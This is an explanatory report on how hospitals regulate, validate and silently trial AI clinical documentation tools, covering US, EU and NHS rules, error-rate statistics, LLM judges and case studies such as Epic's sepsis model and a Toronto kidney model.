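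For software that is legally a medical device, the duties after sale fall mainly on the manufacturer. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new FDA review. The manufacturer can have some changes reviewed in advance by including a predetermined change control plan in its application. The plan describes the expected changes, how the manufacturer will test each one, what results it will accept and what the risks are. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application, as long as it follows the plan and the intended use stays the same.

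Such a plan suits a company that retrains its own model, for instance on scans from more hospitals, and can promise that sensitivity will stay above a stated level. It is less clear how one would work for a product built on a general-purpose language model, because the manufacturer doesn't control the provider's next model. The manufacturer could still commit to a test that any replacement must pass. The council's guide recommends that hospitals require compliance with these plans in their contracts.

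### US rules for record systems

Another set of US rules applies to record vendors such as Epic, whose systems are federally certified. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) reports that in January 2026 these vendors had to give customers detailed information, known as a model card, about predictive AI tools supplied with the certified system. The card includes the tool's intended use, its training data and the schedule for updating and revalidating it, which is close to what a hospital needs to know about future changes. The rule did not cover independent scribe companies that sold directly to hospitals.

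ONC, the office in charge of certification, proposed to "fully remove" the model card requirements (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*). It argued that the cards had not shown clinical usefulness, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. Under the proposal, the requirements would end on the day the final rule is published (Holland & Knight, 2026).

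ONC has now issued that final rule and scheduled an information session for 29 October 2026. The announcement, *HTI-5 Final Rule*, says that the rule "removes and revises requirements" but leaves the details to separate fact sheets and does not mention model cards. Until a hospital has confirmed that the rule keeps the model card requirement, it should assume that it has to ask for the model card information in the contract.

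### Duties in the EU and the NHS

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties directly on "deployers", organisations that use an AI system in their work. The main duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices that need an outside body's approval before sale. A hospital that uses one must follow the supplier's instructions, assign trained people to oversee it, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to think the system poses a risk to patients, it must stop using it and tell the supplier and the authorities.

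These duties were due to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to August 2028. Either way, they don't yet bind hospitals. They may never cover a basic scribe, because a product that only drafts notes may not be a medical device.

European data protection law already applies to both kinds of product. A vendor that processes patient data for a hospital needs the hospital's authorisation before bringing in another company to process it. If the hospital has given general permission, the vendor must still tell the hospital about any new or replacement company so that it can object. The UK has kept the same rule.

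In England, the NHS has a more direct safety duty. The DCB0160 standard requires an organisation that deploys a health IT system to appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards and write a safety case, which is a reasoned argument that the system is safe enough to use. A companion standard, DCB0129, places similar duties on the manufacturer. In its 2025 guidance on ambient scribes, NHS England applies both standards to these products and says that using generative AI to summarise a consultation is likely to make the product a medical device. The same scribe could therefore be regulated as a medical device in England but treated as an administrative tool in the United States.

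### What a model swap triggers

If a vendor replaces the model behind an ordinary discharge summary tool and changes nothing else, the consequences depend partly on whether the new model comes from the same provider.

| Source of duty | Newer model, same provider | Model from a different provider |
|---|---|---|
| US contract with no AI clauses | No notice to the hospital | The vendor needs a privacy agreement with the new provider, but need not consult the hospital |
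| The council's sample clauses | Notice, testing, and a revalidation report from the vendor | The same, plus a contract amendment and the hospital's approval |
| Joint Commission certification | No specific duty; the hospital's own monitoring continues | The same |
| FDA, if the tool is not a device | None | None |
| EU and UK data protection law | Usually none | The vendor must tell the hospital, which can object |
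| NHS standard DCB0160 | The hospital must assess the risks of the change | The same |

The sample contract's strongest protection comes from its privacy clauses. Changing the outside AI services that handle patient data requires an amended contract, a new privacy assessment and approval through the hospital's governance process. Switching from OpenAI to Anthropic would clearly trigger these requirements, but switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 on the same Microsoft cloud might not, because the same companies would handle the same data in the same way. European data protection law makes a similar distinction. Neither rule matches clinical risk very well, since a newer model from the same provider can also omit information that the old one included.

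The FDA's test doesn't help here either. If the old tool was outside device regulation, switching to the new model doesn't change that unless the output starts to do something different, such as recommending treatment. If the tool is a device, the manufacturer would have to decide whether the swap needed a new review or was covered by a plan the FDA had already authorised.

Only the NHS standard requires the hospital itself to assess a routine model replacement for clinical safety. The standard covers updates and other modifications as well as the first installation, but the safety officer can assess a change only if someone reports it. In the United States, if the contract has no clause on model changes, a vendor would probably break none of these rules by replacing the model in an ordinary scribe or summary tool without telling the hospital.

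## Local validation before use

Local validation means testing a tool on the hospital's own patients, records and workflows, in the version that staff will use. Neither the FDA nor the Joint Commission tests ordinary scribes and summary tools, so a US hospital usually has to do its own testing to learn how well one works on its patients.

A vendor may offer benchmark scores instead. A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases, such as medical exam questions, on which anyone can compare models. A model that scores well on one task can do badly on another. Xu, Pythoud and colleagues (2026), in *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital*, tested six models on French records at Lausanne University Hospital. For the easiest task, they hid two sentences about a purple dinosaur called Jackson in discharge letters and asked what colour the dinosaur was. Llama 3.1 scored 99.8% on a measure that penalises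 both misses and false alarms. But all six models did badly at summarising discharge letters. The gap between the two tasks matters more than the scores themselves, which are weak evidence about the large commercial models inside most products because the tested models were small enough to run on the hospital's own hardware.

A test at another hospital, known as external validation, is better evidence because it uses real patients. However, the other hospital may treat different people, write its notes differently or have set up the product another way.

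Many hospitals also run a pilot and ask clinicians whether they like the tool. Their opinions are useful, but a doctor can like a summary because she hasn't noticed what it leaves out. Kahl and colleagues found that when physicians at UC San Diego tried Epic's chart-summary tool, they marked some summaries as positive and then criticised them in their comments.

### The sepsis score that did worse than advertised

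Hospitals learned the value of local testing from older software. In 2018 Epic released a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from studies at three sites. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports a combined AUROC of 0.65 from three outside studies, with large differences between hospitals.

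In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest several possible reasons, including the model's use of antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics generally already suspects an infection, so a score that rises afterwards gives little warning.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four US health systems. It beat the first version at all four, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, but the sites needed very different alert thresholds. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to send alerts at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare at 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more cases. At the lower threshold,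 only 13% of the patients flagged at Michigan had sepsis. Wong and colleagues recommend local validation for any hospital that adopts the new version. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

Epic now supplies software for this kind of testing. In a 2024 interview that UC San Diego republished, the company said its validation suite would collect the data automatically and show a model's performance by age, sex and race. Epic executives said that rural hospitals and big-city cancer centers see different patients and work differently, so each should run its own tests. Christopher Longhurst, UC San Diego's chief medical officer, agreed, and called national testing laboratories "necessary but not sufficient". He attributed 70 to 80% of the benefit of his hospital's sepsis program to local factors, such as who received the alert and how staff were trained.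 This is only one executive's estimate, but it is a reason to test the workflow along with the model.

Epic's software was free, and hospitals could also use it on other companies' models. But Axios' *Epic releases first open-source tool to test, monitor AI models* (2024) reported that the first release did not cover generative AI, so it did not help hospitals test AI-generated summaries.

### Testing a summary tool, step by step

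A hospital that wants to buy a tool to draft the hospital-stay section of discharge summaries should first write down exactly what the tool is for. *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction* (Saha and Edgcomb, 2026) recommends defining what the model should find, the form of its output and how to score it. For a summary, the definition should also name the reader. The San Diego tool used one prompt for everybody, although emergency physicians and primary care doctors look for different things in a chart.

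The hospital then runs a random sample of recent discharges through the product as installed, so that the test covers the vendor's retrieval software as well as the language model. It should give the product only the notes that existed when a doctor would have asked for the draft, because notes written later may make the draft better than it would be in actual use.

Validation samples can leave out awkward cases. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* used 100 admissions of four to eight days, so its results don't show how the tool handles a two-month stay. In Groningen, Mehri and colleagues could not compare their sample with all the hospital's discharges from the same period, so they could not tell whether some departments were over-represented. A hospital can avoid this problem by counting each department's discharges before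 it draws the sample.

Staff should set aside some of the cases for refining the prompt and not use them to measure performance. Saha and Edgcomb used 100 synthetic notes to improve their prompt and a separate 200 to test it, and the same principle applies to real notes. If staff adjust a template until it works on certain cases, its score on those cases will be too high. They should also record the model version and settings so that the hospital can later identify what passed.

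To build the reference set, two clinicians independently read each record and list the facts that a good summary must include, such as the main diagnosis, medication changes, pending test results and the follow-up plan. A third clinician settles any differences. The first two should make their lists before they see the tool's draft, because a fluent draft could influence what they think is important. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for studies of medical summaries, requires at least two independent experts for each review and a statistical justification for the number of experts.

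**Measuring agreement.** The clinicians then check the drafts, and the hospital measures how often they agree. A simple percentage can mislead when errors are rare. Imagine that two clinicians check the same 100 statements and each marks ten as unsupported, but only five of those are the same. They agree on 90 statements. Two people who each marked ten at random would still agree on about 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

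kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so 0.44 is much less impressive than 90%.

Real clinicians disagree about as much as the two in this example. In *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), three clinicians checked each of 13,290 statements from summaries against patients' notes. For single claims from AI-written summaries, they agreed 88.5% of the time, but only 34% of the time when at least one clinician had marked the claim as not supported. Some drop is inevitable because the second figure excludes claims that all three accepted, but the disputed claims are the ones the hospital most needs to get right. In the example above, the clinicians would report five errors if both had to agree and 15 if either one was enough, so the hospital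 has to choose its rule before counting.

Hospitals should grade errors by severity, so that a misspelled street name does not count as much as a wrong dose. UC Davis Health, in California, asked physicians to rate each error in an ambient scribe's drafts from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if left uncorrected. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) gives examples for each grade.

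| Severity | Example from the UC Davis drafts |
|---|---|
| 0 | Attributed the clinician's remark about a dose to the patient's parent |
| 1 | Included an irrelevant detail, such as the patient's ability to use a computer |
| 2 | Reported electrocardiogram results as echocardiogram results |
| 3 | Wrongly stated that the patient was taking methadone |
| 4 | Wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes |
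| 5 | Left out a CT scan that the clinician had discussed |

These grades are personal judgments. One physician gave only a 3 to a draft that added an instruction to increase a dose, contrary to the treatment plan. Another physician might well have given it a 5, which is a good reason to have two people grade the serious errors.

**Checking subgroups.** A good average can hide poor results for some patients. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a study of 710 emergency visits in which an AI scribe's notes were about as good as human scribes' for adults, but worse for children. Accents and dialects may matter too. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* cites research in which speech recognition made twice as many errors for Black speakers. That research didn't test finished notes, so a hospital would have to check whether the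 language model corrects the errors or carries them into the notes. Only 23% of the studies in the review *Large language models in healthcare* reported any analysis of bias.

**Setting pass marks.** The hospital should decide what counts as a pass before anyone sees the results, since it's easy to find reasons to accept a tool that people already like. It might require that no more than 1% of summaries contain an error graded 4 or 5, and set a separate limit for missing follow-up plans.

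A single overall score is a poor basis for approving a model, because a more dangerous draft can score higher than a safer one. UC Davis gave each draft up to one point in each of four categories (information wrongly included, omissions, hallucinations and bias) and subtracted 0.2 points for each grade of severity. A draft whose only error was a hallucination of the highest severity would score 3 out of 4, while a draft with three errors of severity 2, each in a different category, would score 2.8.

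### Checking a summary one fact at a time

Reviewers find it easier to agree about a single claim than a whole paragraph. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, developed a method for splitting a text into short statements that each contain one piece of information. The score is the share of those statements that a trusted source supports:

score = supported statements ÷ all statements

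FActScore splits a model's sentences into individual facts and measures the percentage that a chosen source supports. In a test using Wikipedia as the source, ChatGPT's biographies of 183 people scored 58%. Splitting the sentences mattered because 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported facts.

The method assumes that all facts are equally important, that the source clearly either supports each one or doesn't, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. None of these assumptions holds for medical records. For example, a summary with 30 facts scores 29 out of 30, or 97%, if its only mistake is to describe a severely narrowed heart valve as moderately narrowed. The hospital therefore also needs to grade errors by severity.

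VeriFact applies the same idea to patients' records. The program splits both a summary and the patient's record into statements. For each statement in the summary, it looks up to 50 related facts from the record and uses a language model to classify the statement as supported, not supported or not addressed by those facts. In one example, VeriFact accepted 27 of the 30 statements in an AI-written summary of a 77-year-old man's stay. It rejected the statement that doctors had intubated him because of worsening septic shock, since the nursing notes listed a procedure as the reason.

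On AI-written summaries, the best versions of VeriFact matched the clinicians' final verdicts for 88.8% of single claims and 92.7% of whole sentences. Chung and colleagues conclude that it checks facts at least as well as the average clinician. The comparison slightly favors VeriFact, because they compared it with a verdict that several clinicians had settled together but compared individual clinicians with one another. A group verdict contains fewer errors to disagree with. The same language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote the summaries, split them up and judged them, so it could have repeated its own errors.

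VeriFact also treats everything in the record as true, including old mistakes that someone has copied from note to note. It checks only the statements in the summary, so it can't detect omissions. A summary that left out a kidney transplant assessment could score 100%.

To find omissions, reviewers have to start with the facts in the reference set and look for each one in the draft. CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* recommends DocLens for this. The method extracts the important facts from an expert's summary and measures how many of them the AI's summary covers. A hospital without a reference set can still count unsupported claims, but it will miss omissions, which may be more common.

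This takes a lot of time. The clinicians in the VeriFact study spent 1,618 hours on their verdicts, about two and a half minutes each. At that rate, two clinicians checking 100 summaries of 30 statements each would need about 240 hours in total.

### Language models as judges

A faster option is an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. It first needs to be calibrated by comparing its grades with clinicians' on the same cases and adjusting its instructions until the two are close enough.

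*Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes how to use language models to grade clinical summaries. The researchers started with the PDSQI-9, a scoring guide for clinicians from *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025). It covers nine qualities of a summary, including accuracy, thoroughness and whether the language stigmatises the patient. Seven physicians had used it to grade 200 summaries. The researchers gave several language models the same notes, summaries and guide. They used 160 of the summaries to develop these automated judges and kept 40 for the final test.

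The best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, came close to the physicians. Its intraclass correlation, a measure of how consistently raters score the same cases, was 0.818, where 1 is perfect. Each grading took 22 seconds and cost about five cents, while a physician needed ten minutes. The researchers ran the judge seven times on each summary and took the middle score, so grading a summary cost about 35 cents.

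High overall agreement with experts doesn't prove that a language model judge catches dangerous errors. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on German texts from University Hospital Essen. In letters to cancer patients, the best setup found 90% of the clinical errors and the worst found 13%. Most of the judges still agreed closely with the experts, because most passages contained no error. A hospital choosing by overall agreement would have rejected the judge that found the most errors, which had the lowest agreement of all, probably because it also raised many false alarms.

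The Essen judges also had biases that would matter in comparing the tool's summaries with doctors'. Depending on the model, they reversed 17% to 34% of their choices when the researchers swapped the order of the two texts, and those reversals favored the AI-written summary more often than the human one. Pakull and colleagues conclude that LLM judges can't safely replace experts. They tested only models that a hospital can run on its own servers, so the leading commercial models might do better, but a hospital would need to show that on its own cases.

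A wider review, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), also found mixed results. Of the 134 studies it covered, 13 reported how often LLM judges agreed with experts, with rates from 66% to 96% and a median of 83%. One judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51%, so the choice of comparison can make a judge look much better than it is.

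Li and colleagues also warn that a judge may overlook a related model's errors because both have the same gaps in knowledge. Croxford and colleagues looked for this bias and didn't find it; GPT-4o rated its own summaries more harshly than a rival judge did. Still, using a judge from a different provider is an easy precaution.

It is probably most sensible to have the judge read every summary and have clinicians check those it flags, along with a random sample of those it passes. The random sample shows how much the judge misses. The judge is also a model that its provider can change, so the hospital should record its version too.

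Epic now publishes free tools for this work. Its *evaluation instruments* include the prompt from the Croxford study, which some Epic staff helped to write, and can send results to Epic's validation software. The hospital has to supply the summaries and the judging model. These tools help to fill the gap in the 2024 release, but the company selling the summary tool may also have written the test. Hospitals can read the prompt and check whether it is too lenient by comparing the grades it produces with their own clinicians' grades.

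### Two evaluations in California

In August and September 2024, UC San Diego tested Epic's chart-summary tool before launch. Six emergency physicians and four primary care doctors used it on recent patients' records in a test version of the record system. Epic required them to rate each summary, and the hospital encouraged them to add comments. Of 208 summaries, they rated 133 positive and 75 negative, and they commented on 147. Two specialists in clinical computing then sorted the comments into 11 categories, such as missing, confusing or irrelevant information.

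The specialists' kappa was 0.64, which Kahl and colleagues describe as substantial agreement. It measures whether the specialists understood the comments in the same way. The study didn't test whether two doctors would have found the same errors in a summary.

The evaluation's strengths were that it tested the product as installed, using the hospital's own records, and that the comments gave specific examples of errors. One summary left out a woman's symptoms of premenstrual dysphoric disorder, a severe premenstrual condition, although doctors had changed her medication for it. The researchers raised the possibility of sex bias, which a single case can't establish. The study had no reference set or severity grades, so it could not measure error rates. The researchers concluded that physicians found the tool acceptable as a supplement to reading the chart themselves.

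UC Davis came closer to measuring an error rate. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians used a purchased ambient scribe to draft 7,545 notes and graded 356 of them. Omissions were the most common error (18% of graded notes), followed by hallucinations (11.5%) and information wrongly included (9.3%). Nineteen of the graded notes (5.3%) had an error graded 4 or 5.

With a sample of this size, the true rate of serious errors could plausibly be between about 3.4% and 8.2%. If it was 5.3% across the whole pilot, the scribe produced about 400 drafts with a serious error in two months. Physicians were supposed to correct the drafts before signing them.

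The physicians graded the scribe's notes on their own visits, typically about four hours later. They knew what the patient had said, but they may have forgotten the same details the scribe omitted. They were volunteers, and most graded fewer than the 20 notes requested, although the form typically took only 38 seconds to fill in. Taylor and colleagues suggest that future studies have several reviewers compare each note with a transcript of the visit.

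*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, an evaluation at another medical group, also relied on clinicians to audit their own notes. It argues that independent validation is difficult because vendors keep their models secret. Secrecy makes errors harder to explain, but a second clinician can find them without knowing how the model works, as long as the hospital has kept the recording.

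### How many notes are enough

A hospital that reads 100 notes and finds no serious error might conclude that such errors almost never happen. The arithmetic is less reassuring. If a fraction *p* of all notes contain a serious error, the chance that 100 random notes contain none is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 100 times. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians usually set that chance at 5%:

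(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.03, or 3%

At a rate of 3%, 300 of 10,000 notes would have a serious error. After *n* notes without an error, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3 ÷ *n*, a shortcut called the rule of three.

| Notes read, with no serious error found | True rate could be as high as | Serious errors in 10,000 notes |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 1,000 |
| 100 | about 3% | 300 |
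| 300 | about 1% | 100 |
| 1,000 | about 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 10 |

Under the rule of three, a hospital needs to read at least 300 notes to rule out a serious-error rate above 1%, and more if it finds even one such error. If it reads only 100, it has a 37% chance of finding no serious errors even when the tool makes them in 1% of its notes.

Subgroups need their own samples. If 30 of the 300 notes are about children and none contains a serious error, the true rate of serious errors in children's notes could still be as high as 10%. The hospital could add more children's notes to the sample and report their results separately.

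These limits also assume that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only half, finding none in 100 notes is compatible with a true error rate of about 6%. The notes also have to come from different patients. Running one patient's record ten times shows how much the output varies, but it counts as only one case.

### What a pass covers

If a hospital tests 300 notes and finds no serious errors, it can reasonably say that this version of the tool probably makes serious errors in no more than about 1% of its drafts for similar patients. The hospital learns far more from this test than it could from a benchmark or a satisfaction survey, and the result may well be enough to justify using a tool that drafts text for a doctor to check.

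The result doesn't show how many of the remaining errors doctors will catch when they are busy, or whether the drafts will be as good on live cases, where notes can arrive late or incomplete. It also applies only to the version tested, so a hospital using a newer version would have to test again. It could reuse the reference set and compare the two versions on the same patients.

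## Silent trials

In a silent trial, a hospital runs the tool on live cases as patients come in, but the clinicians treating those patients can't see its output. Reviewers later compare the stored output with the record, or with what happened to the patient. Unlike a test on stored cases, a silent trial can show whether the notes the tool needs have arrived by the time it runs, and whether it can keep up on a busy morning. It is also called a silent evaluation or shadow trial, as McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) note in *Artificial intelligence in context*, and engineers usually call it shadow mode.

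| Test | Cases | Do the treating clinicians see the output? | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | Stored | No | Errors on past records |
| Silent trial | Live | No | Errors, missing inputs and delays in normal conditions |
| Supervised pilot | Live | Yes, while others watch closely | How staff use the tool and what goes wrong |
| Randomised trial | Usually live | Yes, in the group that chance assigns to the tool | Whether the tool changes speed, decisions or patients' health |

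A silent trial mostly adds information about how well the tool runs within the hospital's systems. According to *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, it tests whether the required data arrive reliably and whether slow responses or too many alerts would make the tool impractical.

Hiding the output protects patients from a tool that may not work. It also keeps the predictions from influencing the outcomes they are checked against. If a surgeon saw a prediction that a child would need an operation, and operated partly because of it, the prediction would look correct even if the child had not needed the operation.

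### The kidney model that failed on live scans

The standard example comes from the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model for infants with hydronephrosis, kidney swelling that occurs when urine doesn't drain properly. Some cases resolve without treatment and others need surgery. To tell them apart, doctors repeat ultrasounds for several years and sometimes use tests that involve catheters and radiation. The team wanted to predict from an early ultrasound which children would need surgery.

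The model was first tested on a random fifth of 1,643 kidney observations from 294 patients, and its AUROC was 0.90. From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran it on new patients' scans while the clinical team treated the children as usual, without seeing the predictions. On these 523 observations the AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance. At the threshold the team had chosen, the model flagged every kidney as needing surgery. Its sensitivity was therefore 100%, and its specificity, the share of kidneys not needing surgery that it left unflagged, was zero.

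The team suspected three causes. The new patients were younger (35 weeks on average, compared with 61), the balance of left and right kidneys had shifted, and the images looked different even after the same processing. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. Removing the effect of either age or side raised it to 0.57 at best.

The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs, which lose a little detail when compressed, and the new ones were PNGs, which don't. When the team converted the new scans to JPEGs, the AUC rose to 0.85.

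That figure comes from the same scans the team had used to find the fault, so a second silent trial is better evidence. For that trial, the team retrained the model on both sets of scans and tested it on 711 new observations from 202 patients, where its AUC was 0.91. A version that used only the image scored 0.92, so age and side had hardly mattered. The repaired model still wrongly flagged 46% of the kidneys that didn't go on to surgery. The team counted a kidney as needing surgery if surgeons had operated on it, which depends partly on the surgeon and the family.

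The model had passed the first test, which used the hospital's own patients. A summary tool could fail in a similar way if a new type of note never reached its model.

### How hospitals run silent trials

In 2026 Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues published a worldwide review of silent trials in the journal *Nature Health*. They found huge variation in the trials' methods and measures, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). Some trials used measures with no clinical value. Others reported the bare minimum, with no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. No formal guidelines for silent trials exist. Melissa McCradden, who worked on both this review and the Toronto study, leads a project to write some and wants silent trials to become mandatory.

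McCradden is an advocate, but other reviews also describe an unsettled field. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, call this stage of testing "conceptually unsettled". *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* covers programs that predict when hospital patients will get worse. Silent evaluations of these programs lasted from two weeks to ten months, averaging 4.4 months, and only two groups used the same measures before and after launch.

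The right length for a silent trial depends partly on how long the true answer takes to appear. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026) describes how software bought from the company Annalise ran in shadow mode at seven NHS trusts in Greater Manchester. The software can detect 124 findings on a chest X-ray, and the trusts had to decide which findings should move a scan up the reporting queue. In about two months it analysed 13,802 X-rays that GPs had requested.

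The silent run was too short to learn which patients had lung cancer, so the team measured sensitivity on 1,282 older X-rays from patients with confirmed cancer and used the live X-rays to estimate the workload. The trusts settled on a list of 32 findings, which would have caught 95.9% of those cancers and moved 21.6% of the live X-rays up the queue. A longer list of 41 would have caught 97.3% but moved 37.9%. Radiologists had already reported something abnormal on all the older X-rays, so the sensitivity figures don't cover cancers that they had missed. The silent run gave the trusts a realistic idea of the workload, and they used the results when preparing their DCB0160 safety case.

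### Summaries and scribe drafts

A silent trial of discharge summaries involves less waiting, because the facts a summary should contain are already in the record. The model's drafts are also easy to hide from doctors. Whenever a doctor opens the discharge form, the vendor's software could generate a draft and store it while the doctor writes the summary as usual. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends this kind of trial for high-risk uses of language models.

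An ambient scribe can also run silently, with clinicians writing their notes without seeing its drafts. Patients and clinicians will still know about the trial because the scribe has to record the consultation. These notes are valuable for checking the scribe because its drafts haven't influenced them. After launch, the hospital will have fewer such notes because most will start from the scribe's text.

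A reviewer may find that the tool's hidden output flagged something dangerous that the doctors missed, such as an abnormal result with no follow-up. The hospital should decide before the trial who will tell the clinical team, and how quickly.

The best-documented silent run of a language model in patient care took place at Penda Health, a group of clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to look for mistakes during a visit. It runs whenever a clinician finishes an important field in the record, such as the diagnosis, and returns a green, yellow or red response. Penda randomly chose half its clinicians to see the alerts. For the others, the software called the model and logged its answers but displayed nothing.

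### Substitutes for chat tools

A chat tool can't run hidden in this way because it needs a clinician to type a question, and that clinician wants to see the answer.

Singapore General Hospital instead let staff consult a chatbot, but only after they had made their own decision. In *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)*, Ke, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave five nurses and five junior doctors a chatbot that used 35 of the hospital's protocols to answer questions about preparing patients for surgery. Of its first 80 answers, 78 were accurate. The researchers then asked it the same questions twice more, and 232 of all 240 answers were accurate.

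The chatbot got one question wrong all three times, advising a patient to stop the diabetes drug empagliflozin one day before surgery instead of three. The hospital's protocol had named only a related drug as an example. After staff added empagliflozin to the protocol, the chatbot answered correctly all three times.

Ke and colleagues call this a silent deployment, but it meets the second condition only loosely. Although the answer couldn't affect the decision about that patient, the staff saw it and may have remembered it for the next patient. People who have already decided may also ask clearer questions than people who are stuck.

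Duke Health, in North Carolina, ran a controlled experiment instead. Its tool, Scout, answers questions about one patient's record and links each claim to its source. *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, by Gao, Balu and colleagues, describes the trial. Senior physicians in seven specialties each wrote a realistic task, such as preparing a case for a meeting of cancer specialists, and picked ten patients' charts for it. Twenty staff members each did their specialty's task for all ten patients, using Scout for five and the ordinary record system for the other five, with the two methods in random order. This is called a crossover trial, because each person's work with one method is compared with their own work with the other.

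The tasks took an average of 6.0 minutes with Scout and 9.7 without it, a reduction of 37.6%. Physicians scored each answer from 0 to 10 without knowing which method had produced it. The team had decided beforehand that Scout would fail if its average score could plausibly be more than half a point lower than the average without it. For accuracy, the average was 0.20 points higher with Scout, with a plausible range from 0.20 lower to 0.61 higher, so Scout passed. It also passed on completeness and relevance.

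These scores measure Scout and its users together, because participants had to check Scout's work before handing it in. That is closer to real use than a silent trial can get. However, participants knew they were in a study and may have checked more carefully than they would at the end of a night shift. Only the physician who had written the task scored each answer.

Some uses of a chat tool may be suitable for a silent trial. Yeh, Gao and colleagues analysed 80,465 tasks that Duke's staff gave Scout over 11 months (*Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, 2026). Users called up a saved prompt in 19% of the tasks and repeated a prompt word for word for different patients in another 26.5%. A hospital could run its most common prompts automatically on new patients and hide the results, as it would with a discharge summary. This would leave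 out the one-off questions, which made up more than half of the tasks.

### What hidden output can't show

A silent trial cannot show whether clinicians would notice a tool's errors, because they don't see its output during the trial. In April 2026, clinicians testing a Scout prompt for discharge summaries found that the model sometimes misread descriptions of drug doses and added the doses up wrongly. The totals looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how clinicians write such notes could spot the mistake. They caught it before the prompt went into clinical use. A silent trial could have counted these errors, but it could not have shown how often a busy doctor would have missed them and signed the summary.

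A silent trial can't show how many errors doctors would correct, because the drafts are hidden from them. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 drafts contain a serious error. Five of those errors would remain in the signed notes if doctors corrected 90% of them, and 25 would remain if they corrected only half.

Clinicians can also ignore correct output. During the first month at Penda, clinicians who could see the alerts left serious problems unresolved only slightly less often than those who couldn't. Penda could detect this only because it was showing the alerts to some clinicians while hiding them from others. It reviewed the red alerts and found them generally good, so it started coaching clinicians and showing them how they compared with their colleagues. More of them then acted on the alerts. Over the whole study, outside physicians found 16% fewer diagnostic errors in visits where clinicians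 could see the alerts. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study and employed some of the authors.

*High Time for Pathology AI* warns that a silent trial can't directly establish that a tool saves pathologists time. A hospital therefore still needs a supervised pilot or a randomised trial after a successful silent trial.

### Running a new version beside the old one

Once a tool is in use, the hospital can test its next version silently while staff carry on with the current one. Software engineers already do this. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) describes four stages for any change to a model. Engineers first run the new version on a fixed set of prompts. Because a fixed set doesn't reproduce the lengths and volumes of real traffic, they then send the new version copies of live requests and record its answers without returning them to users. If the results are good,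 they release it to a small fraction of users, then to all users. Published examples from hospitals are hard to find, so the rest of this approach is largely extrapolated from engineering.

The method's main advantage is that both versions work from the same notes at the same moment, so differences between patients can't explain differences in the results. Reviewers can concentrate on cases where only one version made a serious error. Imagine 1,000 discharges in which the old version makes 20 serious errors and the new one makes 30, with 12 cases in common:

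errors by the old version only = 20 − 12 = 8

errors by the new version only = 30 − 12 = 18

If the two versions were equally safe, those 26 cases should divide about evenly. Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 about 8% of the time. Even after 1,000 discharges, a 50% rise in serious errors would be worrying but not conclusive. Some differences will also come from the random variation in any model's output. The hospital can measure this variation by running the old version a second time, also hidden, and checking how often its two outputs disagree.

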